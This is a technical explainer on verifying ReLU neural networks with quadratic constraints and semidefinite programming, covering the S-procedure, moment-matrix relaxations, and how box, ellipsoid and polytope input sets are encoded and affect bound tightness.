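# Describing Input Sets and Output Sets by Quadratic Constraints in Neural Network Verification

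## The verification problem and the matrix inequality behind it

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. The set might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, or all sensor readings an autopilot might receive in normal flight. Such sets usually contain infinitely many inputs, and each test covers only one, so testing cannot check them all.

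Some verifiers search exhaustively through the ways a network can behave. They give exact answers, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Others, including semidefinite verifiers, are faster but compute a guaranteed bound on the outputs that may be loose. Semidefinite verifiers work with quadratic inequalities throughout, so the user has to write both the set of inputs and the set of acceptable outputs in quadratic form. There are several ways to do that, and they differ in how tight the bound is and how large the computation becomes.

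### The network and its three sets

A feedforward ReLU network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). With m hidden layers, the network f is

z₀ = x,
zₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, m−1,
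f(x) = Wₘzₘ + bₘ.

Each entry of a hidden vector zₖ is the output of one neuron. The number that enters the neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation.

The input set X contains the inputs of interest, and the reachable set f(X) contains every output the network f produces from them. The safe set contains the outputs the user accepts. The verification problem is to determine whether f(X) lies inside the safe set, in which case the network is safe.

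The reachable set is generally not convex, and computing it exactly is very hard. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, therefore look for an enclosure, a simpler set that provably contains f(X). If the enclosure fits inside the safe set, the network is safe. If part of it lies outside, the test is inconclusive; the network may still be safe, because that part may contain no actual outputs.

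Image classification is the standard use. Suppose x* is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and a network returns ten scores, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. An adversary may change each pixel by at most ε, so X is the box of all x with |xₖ − x*ₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel k. The safe set contains the score vectors in which the correct digit i has the highest score. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), this becomes one linear condition per wrong digit j, requiring the score of j minus the score of i to be negative for every x in X.

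Neural controllers lead to the same kind of problem. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) bounds the outputs of a controller that maps 27 normalized measurements to four control actions for a fixed-wing aircraft. The network uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so the inequalities that describe a neuron are different, but the rest of the method is the same.

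### Why a 1 goes at the end of the vector

A quadratic inequality can contain second-degree terms, first-degree terms and a constant. The expression xᵀPx, with P a symmetric matrix, produces second-degree terms only. Appending a constant 1 to x supplies the rest. If P has the blocks A, b and c (semicolons separate rows), then

[x;1]ᵀ [A b; bᵀ c] [x;1] = xᵀAx + 2bᵀx + c.

Here, a quadratic constraint on a set means an inequality [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 that holds at every point of the set. For example, the interval −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is the solution set of 1 − x² ≥ 0, whose matrix P is [−1 0; 0 1]. The linear inequality 2x ≥ 0 has the matrix [0 1; 1 0]. Fazlyab and colleagues remark that the usual definition in control theory does not include the constant 1 in the vector [x;1], and that they added it so that linear conditions with a constant term would fit too.

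A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, vᵀMv is a sum of squares of linear expressions in v. M is negative semidefinite, written M ⪯ 0, if −M is positive semidefinite. To show that M ⪰ 0, it is enough to check the vectors v whose last entry is 1, which means checking that the quadratic function [x; 1]ᵀM[x; 1] is nonnegative for all x. Scaling then extends the inequality to every v with a nonzero last entry, and taking a limit extends it to the rest.

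Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, define a linear matrix inequality (LMI) as the requirement that F₀ + t₁F₁ + … + tₙFₙ be positive definite (or, in the nonstrict version used here, positive semidefinite). The symmetric matrices Fᵢ are given, and the numbers tᵢ are unknowns. Because the solutions form a convex set, algorithms can find a solution, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs.

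### Three constraints that describe a neuron exactly

For a single neuron, write x for the pre-activation and y for the output, so that y = max(0, x). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built their verifier on the observation that three constraints say the same thing:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y² = xy.

The equation y(y − x) = 0 means that y is either 0 or x. The two linear inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, then leave only the larger of the two. Khalife and colleagues replace the equation with the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0. The solutions stay the same because the linear inequalities already force y(x − y) ≤ 0.

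A verifier uses weighted sums of these constraints. The weights are the multipliers, and the solver picks them. A constraint that is an inequality needs a nonnegative multiplier, or its direction would flip, while an equation can take a multiplier of either sign. With λ free and ν, η ≥ 0, every true input-output pair of the neuron satisfies

2λy(x − y) + 2ν(y − x) + 2ηy ≥ 0.

In the coordinates [x; y; 1], the matrix of this expression is Q = [0 λ −ν; λ −2λ ν+η; −ν ν+η 0]. A whole network has one such triple of multipliers for each neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues also add constraints that link pairs of neurons, using the fact that the line between any two points on the ReLU graph has a slope between 0 and 1. In their experiments, these constraints helped a good deal in networks with several layers but made no visible difference within a single layer.

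### The inequality and its proof

Stack the input, all the hidden vectors and a final 1 into one long vector ξ = [x; z₁; …; zₘ; 1]. Everything the verifier needs is a linear function of ξ. With one hidden layer, so that ξ = [x; z₁; 1], three matrices extract the relevant pieces:

- E_in = [I 0 0; 0 0 1] gives E_in ξ = [x; 1].
- E_mid = [W₀ 0 b₀; 0 I 0; 0 0 1] gives the pre-activations, the neuron outputs and the 1.
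- E_out = [I 0 0; 0 W₁ b₁; 0 0 1] gives E_out ξ = [x; f(x); 1].

Deeper networks need larger matrices of the same kind. Now let P be a matrix with [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 on the input set, let Q be a matrix that collects the neuron constraints, and let S describe the safe set through the condition [x;f(x);1]ᵀS[x;f(x);1] ≤ 0. Define M_in(P) = E_inᵀPE_in, M_mid(Q) = E_midᵀQE_mid and M_out(S) = E_outᵀSE_out. The verifier searches for P and Q such that

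M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

If it finds them, the network is safe. The proof takes any x in X and forms ξ from the values that occur when the network runs on x. Multiplying the inequality by ξᵀ on the left and ξ on the right gives a sum of three numbers that is at most zero. The first number, [x;1]ᵀP[x;1], is nonnegative because x lies in X. The second is nonnegative because the neurons satisfy their constraints. So the third, [x;f(x);1]ᵀS[x;f(x);1], is at most zero, which is the safety condition.

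P describes the input set, and S describes the safe set. The vector that multiplies S on both sides contains x as well as f(x) because some safety conditions involve both. For example, the next state of a linear system under a neural controller is Ax + Bf(x). If the safe set is described by several quadratic inequalities, each inequality needs its own LMI, and each LMI may use its own P and Q.

M_mid depends only on the network, unless the verifier uses local bounds. These are lower and upper limits on each hidden neuron, which many verifiers first compute from the input set. They matter a great deal in practice. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the hidden-layer constraints that these bounds supply, the upper bound their verifier could guarantee on the error rate rose above 90%, too high to be useful.

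We can use the same LMI to compute an upper bound on cᵀf(x) instead of checking a given one. We let S encode cᵀf(x) ≤ d, treat d as an unknown, and minimize it. The problem is still an SDP because d enters S linearly.

### Adding inequalities with multipliers

The main step of the proof is the S-procedure, which is older than neural network verification. Suppose F₀, F₁, …, Fₚ are quadratic functions, and we want to show that F₀ ≥ 0 wherever F₁, …, Fₚ are all nonnegative. It is enough to find multipliers τ₁, …, τₚ ≥ 0 such that F₀ − τ₁F₁ − … − τₚFₚ is nonnegative everywhere. Finding them is an LMI problem. In the verifier, F₀ is the safety condition with its sign reversed, and the other functions come from the input set and the neurons.

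The converse can fail. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, review the case of a single constraint F₁ that is strictly positive at some point, where suitable multipliers exist whenever the conclusion is true. With more constraints, such multipliers may not exist. They give the example of u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, which together imply uv ≥ 1. If multipliers proved this, uv − 1 − τ₁(u² − 1) − τ₂(v² − 1) − τ₃u − τ₄v would be nonnegative for all u and v. Large values of u rule out τ₁ > 0, and large values of v rule out τ₂ > 0. With τ₁ = τ₂ = 0, the expression has a uv term but no u² or v² term, so it is negative somewhere.

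Because a network has several constraints per neuron, the S-procedure may be conservative in nearly every problem a semidefinite verifier handles. The relaxation gap is the difference between the SDP's bound and the true extreme value, and part of it can depend on how the user describes the input and output sets.

### One neuron in full

Take the smallest possible network, y = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1], and prove that y ≤ 1. The answer is obvious, which makes it easy to see what the machinery does. The whole proof is one identity:

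2(1 − y) = (1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + (x − y)² + (1 − y)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms the equation, since everything cancels except 2 − 2y. The first term on the right is nonnegative on the input set, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the other two are squares, so 1 − y ≥ 0.

| Term | Role | Matrix in the coordinates [x; y; 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x² | input constraint, multiplier 1 | M_in = [−1 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1] |
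| 2y(x − y) | neuron equation, λ = 1 and ν = η = 0 | M_mid = [0 1 0; 1 −2 0; 0 0 0] |
| 2(y − 1), the left side with its sign reversed | safety condition y ≤ 1 | M_out = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 −2] |
| −(x − y)² − (1 − y)² | sum of the three rows above | [−1 1 0; 1 −2 1; 0 1 −1] |

The last matrix has eigenvalues 0, −1 and −3, so it is negative semidefinite and the LMI holds. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0 is [1; 1; 1], which corresponds to x = y = 1, the only point where the bound is attained. The linear constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are unnecessary for this proof, so their multipliers are zero.

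A certificate written this way is easy to check. Finding the multipliers requires an optimization solver, but anyone who has them can expand the identity by hand.

### The same bound from the moment matrix

Every SDP has a dual, a second optimization problem that bounds the first, and Raghunathan and colleagues approached verification through this dual. For the single neuron, the matrix ξξᵀ with ξ = [x; y; 1] has entries x², xy, y², x, y and 1. The neuron constraints and the input constraint are linear in these entries. The problem is hard because the matrix must have the form ξξᵀ, and matrices of that form do not make up a convex set. The relaxation drops this requirement and keeps only one of its consequences, that the matrix is positive semidefinite.

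The result is a moment matrix,

Z = [⟨x²⟩ ⟨xy⟩ ⟨x⟩; ⟨xy⟩ ⟨y²⟩ ⟨y⟩; ⟨x⟩ ⟨y⟩ 1] ⪰ 0,

where ⟨xy⟩ is an independent unknown that stands in for the product xy, and likewise for the others. The name comes from probability: if x were random, the averages of these products would form such a matrix. The SDP maximizes ⟨y⟩ subject to ⟨y⟩ ≥ 0, ⟨y⟩ ≥ ⟨x⟩, ⟨y²⟩ = ⟨xy⟩, ⟨x²⟩ ≤ 1 and Z ⪰ 0.

Two test vectors are enough to solve it. With v = [1; −1; 0], the condition vᵀZv ≥ 0 becomes ⟨x²⟩ − 2⟨xy⟩ + ⟨y²⟩ ≥ 0. Since ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩, this gives ⟨y²⟩ ≤ ⟨x²⟩ ≤ 1. With v = [0; 1; −1], the condition becomes ⟨y²⟩ − 2⟨y⟩ + 1 ≥ 0, so ⟨y⟩ ≤ (1 + ⟨y²⟩)/2 ≤ 1. The two test vectors correspond to the squares (x − y)² and (1 − y)² in the identity. The point x = y = 1 attains the value 1, so the relaxation gap is zero here.

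On a lopsided interval the gap opens. Let x range over [−4, 1]. The true maximum of y is still 1, but the best certificate from the same ingredients is

2(25/24 − y) = ⅓(1 − x)(x + 4) + (4/3)y(x − y) + (4/3)(y − x/2 − ¾)²,

which proves only y ≤ 25/24. No choice of multipliers does better, because the moment matrix with ⟨x⟩ = 7/12, ⟨x²⟩ = 9/4, ⟨y⟩ = 25/24 and ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ = 25/16 satisfies every constraint. No actual input produces these values. They exist only in the relaxation.

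A linear program would have found the exact answer here, since the straight line from (−4, 0) to (1, 1) lies on or above the ReLU graph. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the linear relaxation is tighter than the SDP for a single neuron. The SDP is worth the computation when neurons interact. In their example, two neurons compute y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs in [−1, 1], the true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2. The linear program bounds each neuron separately and returns 3, while the SDP returns 1 + √2, about 2.41.

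The experiments on handwritten digits show a much larger difference. On a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and ε = 0.1, the SDP failed to certify 18% of 1,000 test images, while the linear program failed to certify any. An attack algorithm fooled the network on 9% of the images, so the true error rate lies between 9% and 18%. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program.

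*(DNN)^2* (2026) continues work on the moment side and points to two weaknesses of the plain relaxation. First, the number of unknowns in the moment matrix grows with the square of the network's size, which exhausts memory. Second, Z ⪰ 0 does not force individual entries to be nonnegative, even where they stand for products of nonnegative quantities. The paper cites earlier experiments in which removing the nonnegativity requirement from a formulation that included it led to relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

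### Origins in control theory

The method came to neural networks from control engineering. Boyd and colleagues trace LMIs back to about 1890, when Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a linear differential equation is stable exactly when a certain matrix inequality has a solution. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied Lyapunov's ideas to control systems with one nonlinear component, and solved the resulting inequalities by hand. Vladimir Yakubovich proved the single-constraint case of the S-procedure in 1971. There was no fast way to solve large LMIs until 1988, when Nesterov and Nemirovskii introduced interior-point methods for them.

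Control engineers had long used quadratic constraints in place of components that were too difficult to analyze directly. Fazlyab and colleagues treated a neural network's activation functions as such components, and from 2019 their three-term inequality allowed verification with input sets and safe sets of many shapes. Khalife and colleagues still use this inequality in 2026, with tighter constraints for the neurons.

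## When a quadratic description of a set is good enough

The verifier's LMI works with any matrix P that satisfies [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 on the input set. Every set has infinitely many such matrices, but a practical verifier lets the solver choose from only a subset of them. A poorly chosen subset can make the bound loose, or even infinite, although every matrix in it satisfies the inequality.

### The cone of valid matrices

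A symmetric matrix P is valid on X if [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 for every x in X. The set of all such matrices, C(X), is a convex cone because sums and nonnegative multiples of valid matrices are also valid.

Each P in the cone defines a region of points x satisfying [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0, which contains X and is usually larger. The safety proof uses the assumption that x lies in X only to establish this inequality, so the certificate proves safety for the whole region. Choosing P therefore means choosing an outer approximation of X. Fazlyab and colleagues make P an unknown of the SDP so that the solver can fit the approximation to the safety property being verified.

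The square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 shows the effect. For any γ₁, γ₂ ≥ 0, the inequality

γ₁(1 − x₁²) + γ₂(1 − x₂²) ≥ 0

is valid on it. If both weights are positive, the region is an ellipse through the four corners. Suppose we want an upper bound on 3x₁ + x₂, whose true maximum is 4, at the corner (1, 1). Equal weights give a disc of radius √2, and the maximum over the disc is √20, about 4.47. With γ₁ = 3γ₂ the region is the ellipse 3x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4, which touches the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 4 exactly at the corner, so the bound is 4. To bound x₁ alone, the best choice is γ₂ = 0, which turns the ellipse into the strip |x₁| ≤ 1. No single P is best for both questions.

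If the solver could use all of C(X), the valid inequalities would describe any closed set X exactly. For a point p outside X, some ball around p with radius r misses X, so |x − p|² − r² ≥ 0 is valid on X and fails at p. But the solver needs C(X) written as LMIs, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for most sets. Verifiers instead fix a short list of valid matrices P₁, …, Pₖ and let the solver form τ₁P₁ + … + τₖPₖ with nonnegative multipliers. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, prove that this infinite family rules out the same points as the k inequalities on the list. A point that violates one of the k inequalities also violates the combination that puts all the weight on that inequality.

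### An exact description that proves nothing

A description of X is valid if every point in X satisfies all its inequalities. Without validity, a certificate might not cover all of X. The description is exact if, in addition, no point outside X satisfies all the inequalities. Validity and exactness depend only on the set and its description. The relaxation gap also depends on the network, the constraints on its neurons and the output in question, and it can be nonzero even when the description is exact.

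Take the single neuron y = max(0, x) on [−1, 1] again, and describe the interval by 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0 only. This description is exact. A proof that y ≤ d would be an identity

2(d − y) = a(1 − x) + b(1 + x) + 2λy(x − y) + 2ν(y − x) + 2ηy + squares,

where a, b, ν and η are nonnegative, λ is free, and "squares" is a sum of squares of linear expressions. Apart from the squares, no term contains x². The squares therefore cannot contain x at all, since their x² terms could not cancel each other. That leaves 2λy(x − y) as the only source of an xy term, so λ = 0. Now nothing cancels a y² term either, and the squares reduce to a constant. Comparing the coefficients of y gives −2 = 2ν + 2η, which is impossible. The SDP cannot prove y ≤ d for any d, however large.

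The moment matrix shows where the proof breaks down. For every t ≥ 0, the values

⟨x⟩ = 0, ⟨y⟩ = t, ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ = 2t², ⟨x²⟩ = 4t²

satisfy all the constraints, and ⟨y⟩ grows without limit. They are the averages of two equally likely cases, x = 2t with y = 2t, and x = −2t with y = 0. In both cases y is the correct output for x. Once t exceeds ½, both inputs lie outside [−1, 1], but the linear constraints restrict only the average input, which is 0.

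The product (1 − x)(1 + x) ≥ 0 repairs this. It becomes ⟨x²⟩ ≤ 1, and the certificate for this neuron in the previous section then proves y ≤ 1. With the product on the list, the linear inequalities are no longer needed, because

2(1 − x) = (1 − x²) + (1 − x)²,

and likewise for 1 + x. The reverse derivation fails, since no sum of nonnegative multiples of 1 − x and 1 + x and squares can produce the term −x².

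A working verifier would probably return a finite bound here, because it would also have local bounds. Interval arithmetic gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, so y(1 − y) ≥ 0 and ⟨y²⟩ ≤ ⟨y⟩. Since ⟨y⟩² ≤ ⟨y²⟩ in any moment matrix, ⟨y⟩ ≤ 1. But this is the same upper bound that interval arithmetic already gave, so the SDP does not improve it.

### Why a redundant inequality can tighten the bound

Multiplying the linear inequalities 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0 gives (1 − x)(1 + x) ≥ 0, so the product excludes no point that they allow. The S-procedure only multiplies inequalities by constants and adds them, so the user has to supply any products in advance.

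Every moment matrix is an average of matrices ξξᵀ over finitely many points, and the SDP imposes each constraint only on the average. An inequality can therefore be redundant for single points, because the other constraints imply it there, and still exclude averages that satisfy those constraints. Brown and colleagues call such an inequality a strengthening constraint when it is redundant for the exact problem and tightens only the relaxation.

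They also show how to make a constraint hold at every point of the average. To make a linear expression aᵀz equal v, the SDP can require that aᵀz has average v and (aᵀz)² has average v². The variance is then zero, so aᵀz = v at every point. An inequality aᵀz ≤ v first becomes the equation aᵀz + s = v, with a slack variable s ≥ 0. The same two requirements make this equation hold at every point, but s may still be negative at some of them, because an ordinary SDP can only require the average of s to be nonnegative.

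Requiring ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ ≥ 0 for each pair of slacks recovers part of what is missing. In the interval example, the slacks are 1 − x and 1 + x, and ⟨(1 − x)(1 + x)⟩ ≥ 0 is the product that made the bound finite. Brown and colleagues prove that, in general, once an SDP contains the slacks, the paired equations and the nonnegative entries, multiplying the same linear inequalities together adds nothing.

### One quadratic inequality: the S-lemma

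If a single quadratic inequality describes the set, all the valid matrices are known. *ORF 523 Lecture 12* (Hall, 2017), a set of Princeton lecture notes, states Vladimir Yakubovich's S-lemma in the sign convention used here. Let q and p be quadratic functions, and suppose q(x̄) > 0 at some point x̄. If p(x) ≥ 0 wherever q(x) ≥ 0, then there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that p(x) − μq(x) ≥ 0 for all x.

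In matrix form, let G be the matrix of q and let X be the set where q ≥ 0. Then

C(X) = { μG + N : μ ≥ 0, N ⪰ 0 }.

This covers every ellipsoid with an interior. The semidefinite slack N never helps the verifier, because M_in(N) is positive semidefinite, so if the LMI holds with P = μG + N, it also holds with P = μG. The solver therefore needs only the one multiplier μ to choose P, and can verify everything it could by searching over all valid matrices.

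The main step of Hall's proof relies on there being only one inequality. Let P be the matrix of p. If no μ worked, duality would give a matrix Z ⪰ 0 on which q has a nonnegative average and p a negative one. Write Z = d₁d₁ᵀ + … + dᵣdᵣᵀ, with the vectors chosen so that dᵢᵀPdⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j, and let v = ±d₁ ± … ± dᵣ. Then vᵀPv is the same negative number for every choice of signs. The value of vᵀGv depends on the signs, but its average over all choices is nonnegative, so some choice gives vᵀGv ≥ 0. Scaling that v so that its last entry is 1 gives a point of X where p < 0, which contradicts the assumption. (If the last entry is 0, a small shift fixes it.) This step can fail with two inequalities, because there may be no choice of signs that satisfies both.

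The condition q(x̄) > 0 rules out sets with no interior. Hall's counterexample is q(x) = −x² and p(x) = x − x². The only point with q ≥ 0 is x = 0, where p = 0, so the implication is true. But x − x² + μx² is negative just to the left of zero for every μ, so no multiplier proves it. The multiplier μ = 1 + 1/(4δ) proves the weaker claim p ≥ −δ for each δ > 0, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 0. Hall also gives a test for the condition, which holds exactly when G has a positive eigenvalue.

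An interval is the solution set of one quadratic inequality too, so the S-lemma settles a question about the lopsided interval [−4, 1]. The SDP with (1 − x)(x + 4) ≥ 0 proved only y ≤ 25/24 there, although the true maximum is 1. By the S-lemma, no other valid P would do better, so the fault does not lie in the description of the input set. The missing inequality is (1 − x)y ≥ 0, which involves the input and the neuron together:

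1 − y = (1 − x)y + y(x − y) + (1 − y)².

P cannot provide that product because it acts only on x and the constant 1. The first two terms on the right add up to y(1 − y), so the local bound 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 also closes the gap.

### Several inequalities: copositive matrices

The S-lemma does not hold in general for larger collections of inequalities. *The S-Procedure via Dual Cone Calculus* (2013) traces this to a loss of convexity. Two quadratic forms together map space onto a convex set in the plane, but the image under three or more need not be convex.

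Some small extensions are still exact. Sturm and Zhang (2001) showed in *On Cones of Nonnegative Quadratic Functions* that an SDP can optimize any quadratic function exactly over an ellipsoid cut by one half-space. In the certificate given by Pólik and Terlaky, the multiplier for the linear inequality is a linear function instead of a constant, and this function must be nonnegative on the ellipsoid. The certificate therefore contains a product of two linear inequalities, much like the one that fixed the interval example.

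For polytopes, the full cone is much harder to handle. The simplest case is the simplex, the set of vectors u with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. Replacing the constant 1 by the sum of the entries turns any quadratic function on the simplex into the form uᵀYu. The function is nonnegative on the simplex exactly when uᵀYu ≥ 0 for every vector u with nonnegative entries. A matrix Y with this property is called copositive. Testing whether a matrix is copositive is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

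For a general polytope Hx ≤ h, the slacks s = h − Hx replace u. Every copositive matrix Γ gives a valid inequality sᵀΓs ≥ 0. Verifiers use an easier family, the sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. *An Alternative Perspective on Copositive and Convex Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Programs* (2020) places this family between the positive semidefinite matrices and the copositive ones. The nonnegative entries are multipliers on the inequalities sᵢsⱼ ≥ 0. The semidefinite part adds nothing to the LMI, for the same reason that N added nothing for an ellipsoid.

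Every copositive matrix up to size four is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and an entrywise nonnegative matrix. For a triangle or a tetrahedron, the products of pairs of side inequalities therefore give the solver everything that any valid P could. From size five on, some copositive matrices are not such sums, and a simplex in four dimensions has valid matrices that this family does not include.

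Verifiers often use only part of the tractable family. On the square, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 is valid, but it can't be derived by adding squares to nonnegative multiples of 1 − x₁² and 1 − x₂². At the point (1, 0), the product is 0 and 1 − x₂² is 1, so the multiplier on 1 − x₂² must be 0. The other multiplier must also be 0, by the same argument at (0, 1). The product would then be a sum of squares, which is impossible because it equals −1 at (2, 0). Omitting a constraint may not matter for a particular network, however, and Fazlyab and colleagues found no benefit from the extra box products in their tests.

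### An exact convex problem for the whole network

Brown and colleagues apply the same ideas to the input set and the network together, and obtain a convex problem with the same optimal value as the original verification problem. They write each pre-activation as λ⁺ − λ⁻, where λ⁺ is the neuron's output. The ReLU is then equivalent to λ⁺ ≥ 0, λ⁻ ≥ 0 and λ⁺λ⁻ = 0. They split the inputs in the same way and add a slack variable for each input inequality, so that every variable is nonnegative.

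The problem has three kinds of constraints:

- Every linear equation, whether it comes from a layer or from the input set, appears together with its squared version.
- For each split variable, ⟨λ⁺λ⁻⟩ = 0.
- The moment matrix is completely positive, which means that it is a sum of terms vvᵀ in which every v has nonnegative entries.

The squared equations force every point in the average to satisfy the layer equations. Because all entries are nonnegative, ⟨λ⁺λ⁻⟩ is an average of nonnegative numbers, which can be zero only if each of them is zero. Every point is therefore an actual run of the network on a permitted input, and an average of actual outputs cannot be lower than the true minimum.

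The theorem applies only to ReLU networks whose input set is a bounded polytope and whose safety condition is given by one half-space, so it does not cover ellipsoidal input sets. The proof relies on a general result by Burer from 2009. It also requires each λ⁺ and λ⁻ to be bounded, which follows from the inputs being bounded.

The exact problem is still hard, since optimizing over completely positive matrices is intractable in general. Brown and colleagues therefore relax complete positivity to double nonnegativity, which requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Any gap in the resulting SDP can come only from the inequalities. The equations still hold at every point, but individual points may now have negative slacks or negative values of λ⁺ and λ⁻.

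They measured the importance of each constraint on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, over the input box [−1, 0.1]². A mixed-integer solver supplied the true minimum. They then removed one group of constraints at a time:

| Removed from the SDP | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Nonnegativity of the matrix entries | relative errors from 243 to 51,000 |
| Squared layer equations | relative errors from 63 to 40,000 |
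| Linear input equations | smallest effect; some bounds stayed exact |

The last row makes sense because a squared equation with right-hand side v² already keeps the average of aᵀz + s at or below |v|. The average slack is nonnegative and every v is positive on this box, so the average of aᵀz is at most v, which is the linear inequality for the average.

With all its constraints, the doubly nonnegative SDP was usually the tightest method compared and was often exact. The method of Fazlyab and colleagues was sometimes exact, and that of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. Both had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative SDP's. Both also omit some of the constraints missing from the stripped-down versions in the table, but they still did far better than those versions, so their strengthening constraints make up for much of the loss. The networks were tiny, though,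 and these differences may be larger or smaller on networks of practical size.

### Recognizing a zero gap

A common test for a zero gap is the rank of the moment matrix. If the solver returns a rank-one matrix ξξᵀ, then ξ is an actual run of the network that attains the bound. A higher rank does not prove that there is a gap. Brown and colleagues construct a network with two inputs in which all four corners of the input square attain the same minimum, −2. Their solver returned approximately −2.0002, which is exact up to the solver's tolerance. They could factor the returned matrix, up to small numerical errors, into four terms, one for each corner.

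Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, also point out that the verifier's LMI and the moment problem can have different optimal values, even though they are duals. The values agree if both problems have optimal solutions and the optimal multipliers form a bounded set. Under those conditions, a zero gap in the moment problem means the verifier's bound is also exact.

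## Boxes as input sets

A box, such as the set of perturbed images in the first section, gives each input coordinate xᵢ its own lower limit lᵢ and upper limit uᵢ, so a box in n dimensions has 2n linear inequalities. The previous section showed that an SDP needs products of such inequalities. The user has to choose which products to include, and the standard encoding includes only n of them.

### One product per coordinate

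Multiplying xᵢ − lᵢ ≥ 0 by uᵢ − xᵢ ≥ 0 gives

(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) = −xᵢ² + (lᵢ + uᵢ)xᵢ − lᵢuᵢ ≥ 0.

Give each of these n inequalities a multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the sum is [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] with

P = [−Γ  ½Γ(l+u); ½(l+u)ᵀΓ  −lᵀΓu].

Fazlyab and colleagues use twice this matrix, which makes no difference because the multipliers can take any scale. For two inputs with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the matrix without the factor of two is P = [−γ₁ 0 γ₁; 0 −γ₂ 0; γ₁ 0 γ₂].

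The n inequalities describe the box exactly. At a point in the box, both factors of every product are nonnegative, so all the inequalities hold. At a point outside the box, some coordinate xᵢ is above uᵢ or below lᵢ. If xᵢ > uᵢ, then uᵢ − xᵢ is negative and xᵢ − lᵢ is positive, so the i-th product is negative and its inequality fails. If xᵢ < lᵢ, the signs are swapped and the product is again negative.

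For an image x* with perturbations of up to ε, the i-th inequality simplifies to (xᵢ − x*ᵢ)² ≤ ε². If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the user tightens lᵢ or uᵢ where necessary, and the set remains a box. Local bounds on hidden neurons also form a box, so verifiers use the same kind of inequality for them. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues point out in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* that this inequality is a product of linear constraints and often tightens the SDP.

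### Ellipsoids through the corners

The ellipses around the square in the previous section have counterparts in every dimension. On the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, the combined inequality is

γ₁x₁² + … + γₙxₙ² ≤ γ₁ + … + γₙ.

At a corner every xᵢ² equals 1, so the two sides are equal. If all the multipliers are positive, the solution set is therefore an ellipsoid that passes through all 2ⁿ corners. Its axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and it extends √((γ₁ + … + γₙ)/γᵢ) from the center along axis i. For other boxes, the ellipsoid is shifted and stretched along with the box.

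Equal multipliers give a ball of radius √n, which is the smallest ball containing the box. This ball has the least volume of any ellipsoid in the family, but it can still give very loose bounds. With 784 pixels its radius is 28, so it implies only x₁ ≤ 28, whereas putting all the weight on γ₁ gives x₁ ≤ 1.

### Linear functions lose nothing

The maximum of cᵀx on [−1, 1]ⁿ is |c₁| + … + |cₙ|. It occurs at the corner where each xᵢ equals sᵢ, the sign of cᵢ. The multipliers γᵢ = |cᵢ| prove it:

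2(Σ|cᵢ| − cᵀx) = Σ|cᵢ|(1 − xᵢ²) + Σ|cᵢ|(xᵢ − sᵢ)².

Since |cᵢ|sᵢ = cᵢ, the identity holds in each coordinate. The ellipsoid touches the plane cᵀx = Σ|cᵢ| at the corner s, as with 3x₁ + x₂ in the previous section.

For a box with half-widths rᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2, the right multipliers are |cᵢ|/rᵢ. They grow without limit as rᵢ approaches zero, which is the same difficulty the S-lemma has with sets that have no interior. It is better to substitute a constant for an input that cannot vary.

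If local bounds show that no neuron's pre-activation changes sign on the box, the network is affine there. Fazlyab and colleagues let the multipliers on these neurons' linear constraints take either sign, so the solver can use the affine formula directly and the bound is exact.

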